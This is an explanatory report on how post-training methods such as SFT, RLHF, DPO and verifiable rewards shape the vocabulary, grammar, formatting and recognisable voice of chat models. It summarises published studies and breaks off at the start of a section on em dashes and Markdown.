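# How post-training shapes the style, register and phrasing of chat models

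## How a base model becomes a chat model

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that answer messages from users. Developers build them in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which can continue a legal contract, a forum argument or a nursery rhyme in roughly the same style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The assistant can still imitate other writers on request, but by default it writes in one fairly recognisable voice that comes largely from post-training.

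### Style, register and phrasing

People often use "style" loosely for everything about how a text sounds. This report separates style from register and phrasing because training can change one without changing the others. The sentence "Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 and brought back rocks" can be used to show the difference.

- Phrasing is the choice of words and constructions for a given content. A change of phrasing alone: "In 1969 astronauts touched down on the Moon and returned with rocks."
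- Register is the variety of language that suits a situation. A move to a formal, technical register: "The crew effected a lunar landing in 1969 and retrieved geological samples."
- Style is a writer's habitual pattern of choices, including sentence shape, length and layout. A rewrite in one familiar style: "In 1969, astronauts did something remarkable: they landed on the Moon, and they brought back rocks."

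A single sentence can show phrasing or register, but style shows only through repetition, such as a colon before a reveal in every other answer. Researchers use reworded sentences to test scoring models. For example, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" to see which version a scoring model would favour.

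### From continuing text to answering

A base model given the prompt "Explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old" may continue the text instead of explaining anything. It has learned which text tends to follow which, and the line could easily come from a list of essay topics. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used this example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the rest of a random web page.

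Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3 for a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked it a question about some computer code, it replied with four multiple-choice options. They chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior, but did not select the outputs in the same way. Both replies are quite reasonable predictions of how the text would continue, and both are in the style of an exercise sheet, which the model inferred from the prompt.

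The same paper introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, whose three training steps became the template for later post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), turns a base model into one that answers prompts by training it on examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and assembled a training set of about 13,000 prompts, which it used to train GPT-3. SFT keeps the pretraining objective, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and changes only the text (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). For the Moon prompt, a contractor writes an answer a child could follow, and training makes that answer more probable, token by token.

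SFT shapes style directly because it trains the model to imitate an example's wording as well as its facts. The model learns how answers open, how they are punctuated and where they stop. Half of the InstructGPT answers to contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that imitates them also learns their length.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Choosing the better of two answers is much quicker than writing a good one, so in the next step the SFT model writes several answers to each prompt and raters paid by the developer rank them. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. On the Moon prompt, one answer might dwell on rockets and gravity while another says that people flew there and took pictures. A rater who prefers the second adds one pair to the data, a preferred answer and a rejected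 one, without giving a reason.

Style can influence the training data because a comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one output. The rater may have liked its simplicity, friendliness or length, and the recorded pair would be the same. Instructions to raters also affect style. OpenAI's guidance for its final evaluations called for clear language without rambling, and told raters to settle close calls by imagining which output they would want from a customer assistant. In effect, OpenAI was requesting a particular register, whether or not anyone intended that. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, but they did not test this. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, so many pairs must reflect one person's taste.

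A reward model turns the pairs into a score for any answer. OpenAI took an SFT model, removed the layer that produces words and trained the rest to output a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to choices:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the answer about pictures scores 2.0 and the answer about gravity scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the answer about pictures about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

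Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices probable. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the pictures and 1.31 if the rater chose gravity, in which case training changes the scores much more.

The resulting reward model can score answers that no rater has read. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by raters in their training data and about 70% of those made by other raters. A reward model also has to infer why raters preferred an answer, and it can get this wrong, for instance by overrating jargon.

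### RLHF, DPO and checkable rewards

The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs prompts but no new human labels; OpenAI used about 31,000. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the model could drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a brake. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, training maximises

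E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers the model currently writes. The second is the KL penalty, based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The divergence is the average, over answers the model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

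The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. A small but consistent bonus for a turn of phrase can offset that loss. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the model being trained may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

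Training an SFT model against a reward model on a set of prompts produces a chat model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Its reply to the Moon prompt, as Axios printed it, began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It plausibly unlocked the voice too, since GPT-3's training data surely included simple explanations for children.

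Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. If a trained model is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. DPO substitutes these scaled log-ratios for r₁ and r₂ and trains the model directly on the stored pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

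RLHF and DPO can affect style differently because they may use different models' wording. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model being trained has just written, while DPO uses stored pairs of answers that may both have come from a different model.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added a stage that they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This stage trains the DPO model on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or obeying an explicit constraint. The model receives a reward only when the program confirms that the answer is correct or the constraint is met. The Moon prompt cannot be used as it stands, because no program can tell whether an answer would satisfy a six-year-old. If the prompt added "in under 40 words", the program could at least check the length. When the program checks only a final number,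 the wording around that number can change as a by-product of training, without being directly rewarded or penalised.

### What has changed since InstructGPT

The InstructGPT and DPO papers describe older pipelines, in which people wrote the example answers or compared the outputs. Much of that human work has since disappeared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit laboratory that also made Tülu. The pipeline for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, differs most from InstructGPT's.

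| | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Contractors wrote them; about 13,000 prompts | Models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated them; about 2.3 million examples |
| Preference pairs | Raters ranked 4 to 9 answers for each of about 33,000 prompts | Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected one; 200,000 prompts |
| Use of the pairs | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
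| Reward in the last stage | The reward model's score | Program checks and a language model as judge; about 100,000 prompts |

Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer in each of those 200,000 pairs would be better, without having human raters choose between them. That assumption is sensible when the aim is better reasoning. Further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers had made their model worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with weaker ones. However, the answers in each pair also differ in their prose, and DPO can't learn the difference in reasoning without also learning some of the difference in prose. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, the team deliberately used the data to shape style, adjusting the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage brevity.

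*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a general move from human raters to AI judges, and attributes it to cost and to the variability of human judgements. It is hard to say how far this move has gone inside the largest companies. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that most frontier models are released without their preference pairs, and examines five public collections instead. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs, so even public preference data is a noisy record of preferences.

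### The limits of comparing a base model with its chat version

One way to study how post-training affects style is to give a base model and its chat version the same prompts and count the differences in their responses. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages, so it cannot show which stage caused a difference. It can also miss changes that one stage made and a later stage reversed.

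The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, and 69.1 again after an extended run of reinforcement learning. In this benchmark, a language model compares chat answers with those of a reference model, and the score is corrected for length. Comparing only the SFT and final scores would miss the changes in the model's chat answers between those stages.

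The base model is also an awkward baseline because it does not naturally answer questions, so some of the measured gap reflects the form of the prompt. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. Recent base models have also already been trained on some assistant prose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training. Some chat models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no public base model. InternLM2 has two candidates, and *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the one with the more obvious name had extra pretraining and is not the parent of the SFT model.

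The OLMo and Tülu families matter so much to research on style because a researcher can put the same prompt to each checkpoint and see where a habit appears. For Tülu 3, Ai2 released the SFT, DPO and final models along with the reward model and the training data, all built on Meta's public Llama 3.1. For Olmo 3, it also released the base model's training data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with public training stages, as well as Tülu and an older model, Zephyr.

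The order of stages varies between models, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but in Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, reinforcement learning comes before DPO and a further alignment stage comes last. DPO's effect is therefore an effect on a different starting model in each family.

Comparing checkpoints also doesn't separate the effects of a training method from those of its data. If a habit appears after DPO, the cause could be DPO itself or the prose in the pairs, and telling them apart requires rerunning the stage with one thing changed. Open recipes make that possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used Ai2's own scripts to rerun OLMo 2's post-training on two starting models, a treated one and a control, with byte-identical data at every stage. It studied the traces that training documents leave in a model, but a causal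 claim about style would need the same design. Such experiments are affordable mainly on small open models. We can only infer that their results apply to the commercial systems most people use, because the companies behind those systems seldom release the intermediate checkpoints needed to test this.

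## How the prose of chat models differs from human prose

The prose of chat models differs from human prose mostly in how often it uses certain words and constructions. Chat models favour words such as "intricate" and "tapestry", abstract nouns, and clauses built on "-ing" verbs, as in this sentence from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model of 2024: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." People write such sentences too, but less often. Researchers measure the difference by counting words or grammatical constructions, or by training a classifier to guess who wrote a text. Counts must be compared with a human baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result a great deal.

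### Word frequencies

Raw counts are misleading when two collections of text differ in size, so researchers divide each count by the number of words in its collection and report the rate per million words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in model-written text and 870 times in a large human corpus, but these counts can't be properly compared without knowing how many words each collection holds.

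In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.10 million words of human text and 4.50 million words from GPT-4o, and found that GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate. If the word had appeared five times in the human text, it would have appeared about 850 times in GPT-4o's.

- Human rate: 5 ÷ 4.10 = 1.22 uses per million words.
- GPT-4o's rate: 155 × 1.22 = 189 uses per million words.
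- GPT-4o's total: 189 × 4.50 = about 850 uses, or one for every ten texts.

Rare words give high ratios that rest on a handful of human examples. In one case, a sixth human use would have cut the ratio from 155 to 129 with no change in the model. A single odd document can also distort the ratios. The smallest base model in the study used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one of its texts repeated the name 308 times.

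Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, used a stricter procedure on scientific abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary, so that both collections covered the same research. They then identified the words that GPT-3.5 used significantly more often than the scientists had, and kept only those that had also spiked in published biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. Twenty-one words met both criteria, including "delve".

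### Grammatical constructions

Even at 189 uses per million words, "tapestry" is only about one word in 5,300. Most of Reinhart and colleagues' 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is about grammar, which affects far more of a text.

Most of their results come from a collection of 12,000 English texts of six types: academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and television and film scripts. The researchers took roughly the first 1,000 words of each text and split them in half. They gave the first half to six models, each of which wrote about 500 words to follow it, and compared these continuations with the human second half. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also told the chat models to continue in the same style, tone and diction. They dropped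 every text for which any model had returned fewer than 100 words, which left 8,290. They had first applied the procedure to the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which gave 9,615 usable texts, but that corpus omits ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons, and the gaps could distort the grammatical counts.

A program counted 66 features in every text, including contractions, types of pronoun and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness"). The linguist Douglas Biber developed the list of features to describe how registers differ. The table gives the human rate for seven of the features and each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

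| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, chat | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("evading Show's heavy blows") | 1.7 | 527% | 261% | 102% |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Paired words or phrases ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 194% | 170% | 97% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 150% | 104% | 83% |
| Passives without an agent ("the model was fitted") | 7.8 | 53% | 89% | 98% |
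| Contractions | 18.1 | 60% | 139% | 129% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 20% | 38% | 105% |

GPT-4o used about sixteen nominalizations per 500 words, compared with about seven for the human writers, and between four and five participial clauses, compared with fewer than one. This made its prose dense and noun-heavy, even though half of the text types were podcasts, blogs and scripts and the prompt had asked for a matching style. GPT-4o also used "because" only a fifth as often as people did, possibly because participial clauses can link ideas in some of the same ways.

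Style varies among chat models. GPT-4o avoided contractions, while the Llama chat models used more of them than people did. Size made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models had similar profiles, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

The Llama columns of the table are the most useful for explaining where the style comes from. The base model stays close to the human rate for participial clauses, nominalizations and paired phrases, while the chat model made from it shifts in the same direction as GPT-4o on all three. Vocabulary changed in a similar way. Both the larger Llama chat model and GPT-4o had "palpable", "intricate" and "camaraderie" among their most overused words, whereas the base model's were largely names and oddities such as "bananas". Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning (here, all of post-training) introduces much of the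 difference. That seems right, although the chat models were following an instruction that the base models never received, and a few differences come directly from it. For example, the Llama chat models overused "continuation" because they sometimes began by announcing one.

Base models don't write quite like people either. The team trained classifiers on the 66 rates to separate each model's texts from human ones. A random forest, which can use combinations of features, was right about 98% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for the Llama chat models and 93–94% for the base models. A simpler classifier, which only adds up weighted features, was right 92–97% of the time for the chat models but only about 76% for the base models. The base models seem to come close to human averages but combine the features in unusual ways. Post-training makes the difference larger and much easier to detect.

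The classifiers were less accurate on text from a different genre and an older model. When the team applied them to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, the one trained on GPT-4o's texts was right 71% of the time, and those trained on the base models did little better than chance.

*llm style*, Reinhart's annotated list of research on how language models write, describes a 2026 study in which Ming, Hernandez and Juzek had base and chat models complete biomedical abstracts. The chat models shifted towards words of Romance origin, which tend to sound more formal in English than Germanic ones. Reinhart wants to see the underlying data before accepting the claim.

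Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design to test 16 models in English and Czech. They measured positions on Biber's dimensions, which group features that tend to rise and fall together. The first dimension in English runs from involved prose, with plenty of "you" and "believe", to informational prose. The team also had a sensible answer to the question of what counts as a large difference. Human texts drift as they go along, so the team scaled each model's shift by the variation between the two halves of the human texts:

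score = average gap between the model's and the human continuation ÷ standard error of the gap between the human halves

Most of the models moved English texts towards the informational end of the scale. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between two halves of the same human text. The chat version of the same model failed completely on some texts. Every model did worse in Czech than in English.

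Post-training doesn't seem to affect all genres equally. When Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a text-completion version, fiction shifted most on the first two dimensions, while press and academic texts barely changed. This is consistent with post-training pulling text towards informational prose, since press and academic texts are already informational. However, the completion version had also gone through RLHF, so it is a poor substitute for a base model.

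The same team found that a model's style can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. When the team replaced a short instruction with ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5's style became closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction. Some of the voice that people hear in a commercial chatbot may therefore come from its system prompt.

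### Repeated sentence templates

Two passages can sound alike without sharing many words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated sentence structure by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. The team defined a template as a sequence that recurred often enough in a collection of texts, and in practice used the 100 most common sequences. They then counted how many texts contained at least one template six words long.

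Eight chat or instruction-tuned models and GPT-4o summarised film reviews, news stories and medical evidence. On average, 95% of the models' film summaries contained a template, compared with 38% of the human texts. For news, the figures were about 90% and 36%. The gap was much smaller for medical evidence, at 88% and 83%, because people also write medical reviews to a formula.

The film result is less striking after accounting for length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. When the team divided the number of templates by the number of words, GPT-4o and the human summaries scored almost the same for films, at 0.041 and 0.040. Llama 3 70B was far more repetitive, at 0.151. For news, GPT-4o used templates at twice the human rate. The evidence supports a tendency towards stock sentence patterns, but how strong that tendency is depends heavily on the model and the task.

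Most of the templates come from pretraining. Shaib and colleagues searched a 10-billion-token sample of the pretraining data for OLMo, Ai2's open model, and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. The list contained 75% of the templates that OLMo produced, but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences from its output. OLMo had also learned to predict the templates by its first saved checkpoint, long before post-training. This is compatible with Reinhart and colleagues' findings that a base model can already produce the constructions and that post-training can change how often it uses them. Shaib and colleagues did not measure template rates before and after post-training, so their study doesn't show how large that change is.

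### "Not X but Y"

Many readers now treat the habit of rejecting one description to offer a grander one as a signature of chatbot prose. An example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, connects the habit with epanorthosis, a figure in classical rhetoric in which speakers correct what they have just said.

Boggia had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) write short texts in several genres, from prompts that did not mention correction. A detector counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version in passages of a few hundred words. These are the rates per 10,000 words.

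| Genre | Human | Claude models | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

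On these figures, the models overused the construction in speeches and underused it in informal answers. The excess in speeches came from the larger models, Sonnet and Opus, which reached 37 and 46, while Haiku was at about the human rate. Promotional copy had a high rate, 26.4, but there was no human baseline to compare it with.

The results are suggestive at best. Each genre had only 17 to 28 passages from the models. None of Boggia's seven tests produced a p-value below about 0.007, the threshold required by a standard correction for multiple tests.

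The detector's errors may matter even more. Boggia checked an Italian version against passages that people had labelled. In model-written text, 82% of its hits were correct, but in human text only 17% were, because people often use "not" and "but" together for ordinary contrasts. If the English detector made mistakes at the same rates, discounting the false hits would raise the ratio for speeches from 2.2 to about 11, and the ratio for informal answers from 0.2 to about 0.8. This rough calculation ignores the cases that the detector missed, but it suggests that the overuse in speeches is more credible than the underuse in informal answers. In Italian, the models also overused the construction in argumentative essays, at 56.9 per 10,000 words compared with about 12 for humans.

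### How the choice of human baseline changes the result

Boggia's table also shows how easily the choice of baseline can create or hide a difference. The Claude models used the construction 22 times per 10,000 words in argumentative essays. That is 1.3 times the rate in human essays, a difference that could easily be chance, but about 9 times the rate in human journalism. A researcher who used the journalism baseline could report a large excess that mostly reflects the difference between essays and news.

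Genre probably also explains some apparent contradictions between studies. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote without them. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* reports the reverse for news, where people used more nouns and adjectives and the models used more pronouns. Both results can be true, because journalists already use many nouns, while people writing essays often argue from their own experience and say "I". The studies also used different models, which alone can reverse a result. In the corpus of Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used first-person pronouns at 62% of the human rate and the larger Llama chat model used them at 108%.

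Milička and colleagues found that the second halves of their English texts were more informational than the first, although the same people had written both. A researcher who compared a model's continuation with the human opening would therefore wrongly attribute some of that difference to the model.

Part of the difference may also come from the age of the human texts. Boggia's human speeches include some by Jefferson and Lincoln, and the fiction that Reinhart and colleagues used came from Project Gutenberg, a public-domain library of mostly old books. Results on their other corpus, which contains contemporary American English, are somewhat reassuring. A classifier trained on the corpus with the older fiction still recognised GPT-4o's texts in the contemporary one with 98% accuracy.

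Chatbots have begun to affect how people write and speak, so recent human text is also an imperfect baseline. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the complexity of online writing varied less after ChatGPT's launch. People may have pasted in a chatbot's words, so speech is a better test of whether their own language has changed. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that linguists have turned to conversational podcasts for this reason.

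*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted talk. The latest version of the study runs to April 2026. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it. The team estimated the expected level from words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had a similar history of use before the release. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed high. In an experiment with 496 people, participants who had played a short game with a chatbot then described new pictures. They kept using the chatbot's choice of synonym 58% of the time, against 23% for the alternative.

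Changes of this size can distort a frequency comparison even when the model's prose stays the same. Suppose a model uses a word 100 times per million and people used it 10 times, a ratio of 10. If human use rises by 44%, the ratio falls to 6.9. If people then start avoiding the word and use it 15% less than they originally did, the ratio rises to 11.8. Comparing the model with human text from before late 2022 avoids this problem, but that text becomes a little more dated every year.

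### Telling one model from another

Researchers can also compare models with one another, without a human baseline. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each and used 10,000 of them to adapt a language model to identify which chat model wrote an answer. On the remaining 1,000 from each, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

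To find out what gave the models away, the team altered the answers and trained the classifier again.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
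| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone identifies a model most of the time. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka, cited by the Reuters Institute, compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar".

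The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret, because rewriting should have removed most of these verbal habits. Sun and colleagues infer that the models also differ in what they say, for instance in how much detail they give. A paraphrase can also preserve an answer's order and length, so some of the remaining signal may come from structure.

With 10,000 examples per model, a classifier can reach high accuracy even if the models write only slightly differently, because it can exploit a small habit that is consistent enough. A classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, so the two can evidently look much alike to a classifier that hasn't learned how they differ.

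Models were easier to identify after post-training. The classifier identified four small chat models with 96.3% accuracy and their base versions with 87.3%, where chance is 25%. Formatting accounts for some of that gap. On formatting alone, accuracy was 77.7% for the chat models and 38.5% for the base models, which mostly write plain text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chat models answered conversational prompts and the base models continued web pages.

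More recent models still have recognisable habits that extend beyond wording. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters even though the models were asked to imitate particular people. In *StoryScope* (2026), described in *llm style*, Russell and colleagues distinguished models by how they constructed 5,000-word stories. Claude's plots escalated unusually little, GPT used too many dream sequences, and Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside.

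Sun and colleagues also tested whether training can pass one model's habits to another. They fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained two copies of a single base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, one on answers from Llama's chat model and the other on answers from Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

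## What the example answers teach

A chat model already has some of its voice after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on preference data. SFT trains the model to imitate the form of the example answers as well as their content, so whoever writes those answers sets the default style.

Contractors wrote the example answers for InstructGPT, but the writers are now mostly other models, such as the two that wrote the examples for Olmo 3 Think. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Olmo 3 Instruct learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Song notes that developers also use curated collections and filtered answers from the model they are training. The examples also teach the model any peculiarities of their source, including the stiff wording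 of literal translations from English.

### How imitation changes the style

For each token of an example answer, the SFT loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose a base model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and 30% of the example answers open that way. If we treat the opening as a choice between "Certainly" and anything else, the average loss is

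−[0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p)]

At p = 0.01 the loss is 1.39. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 at p = 0.3, so training pushes the model towards using the word in 30% of its openings. Perfect imitation reproduces a habit as often as it appears in the examples. Training on a reward has no such stopping point and can keep making a favoured phrase more likely.

The same arithmetic may explain why a modest number of examples can change the style. A set of 1,000 answers may mention the Moon landing once, but hundreds of them may use a bold heading or end with a summary, and each of these pushes the same probabilities in the same direction. The base model can also produce headings and summaries before this training, which only has to make them more likely.

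### The superficial alignment claim

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned this observation into a much broader claim. They had made a capable assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 examples. Their claim, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, was that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment (post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users.

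Some later work supported the superficial alignment hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes a comparison of token probabilities before and after SFT, which found that the changes fell mainly on stylistic tokens. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving as training examples are added well beyond the first few, which is harder to explain if the model already had the abilities. Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" means.

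*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model gains from changes to its final step, the choice of the next token. Such changes accounted for a significant part of alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, but were not enough for reasoning tasks.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked instead how much information a base model needs in order to do a task well. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when the program can use the model's weights:

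C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the weights and P the program. A program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, all of which count toward its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that worked. One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on a test of school mathematics. No base model in the study scored above 30% unaided. The best scores on a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as word limits, required programs of a little over a megabyte.

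These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a pretrained model needs little further training to do many hard tasks. They don't show that post-training adds only style, and that claim is hard to believe given that recent pipelines use millions of examples and long runs of reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results don't measure style. The best evidence that style takes little training to change comes from experiments in which one model imitates another.

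### Em dashes and Markdown

Formatting should be among the easiest things to learn from examples, because it recurs in answers on every subject. Chat models usually format with Markdown, a notation that marks layout with plain characters, such as a hash sign for a heading, asterisks for bold text and hyphens for a list. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that Markdown also explains why chatbots use the em dash, the long dash that many readers now associate with them.

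The argument starts with pretraining data, which contains a lot of Markdown from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. That text uses various kinds of dashes to separate units, and a model trained on it learns a general tendency to mark structure with dashes. When told to write plain prose, the model drops headings and bullets but keeps the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency, depending on the developer. The proposed link is one of habit, since the em dash isn't part of Markdown's syntax.

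Freeburg asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, then asked again for flowing paragraphs without Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on only three topics. The table gives rates per 1,000 words. "Markdown features" are headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists.

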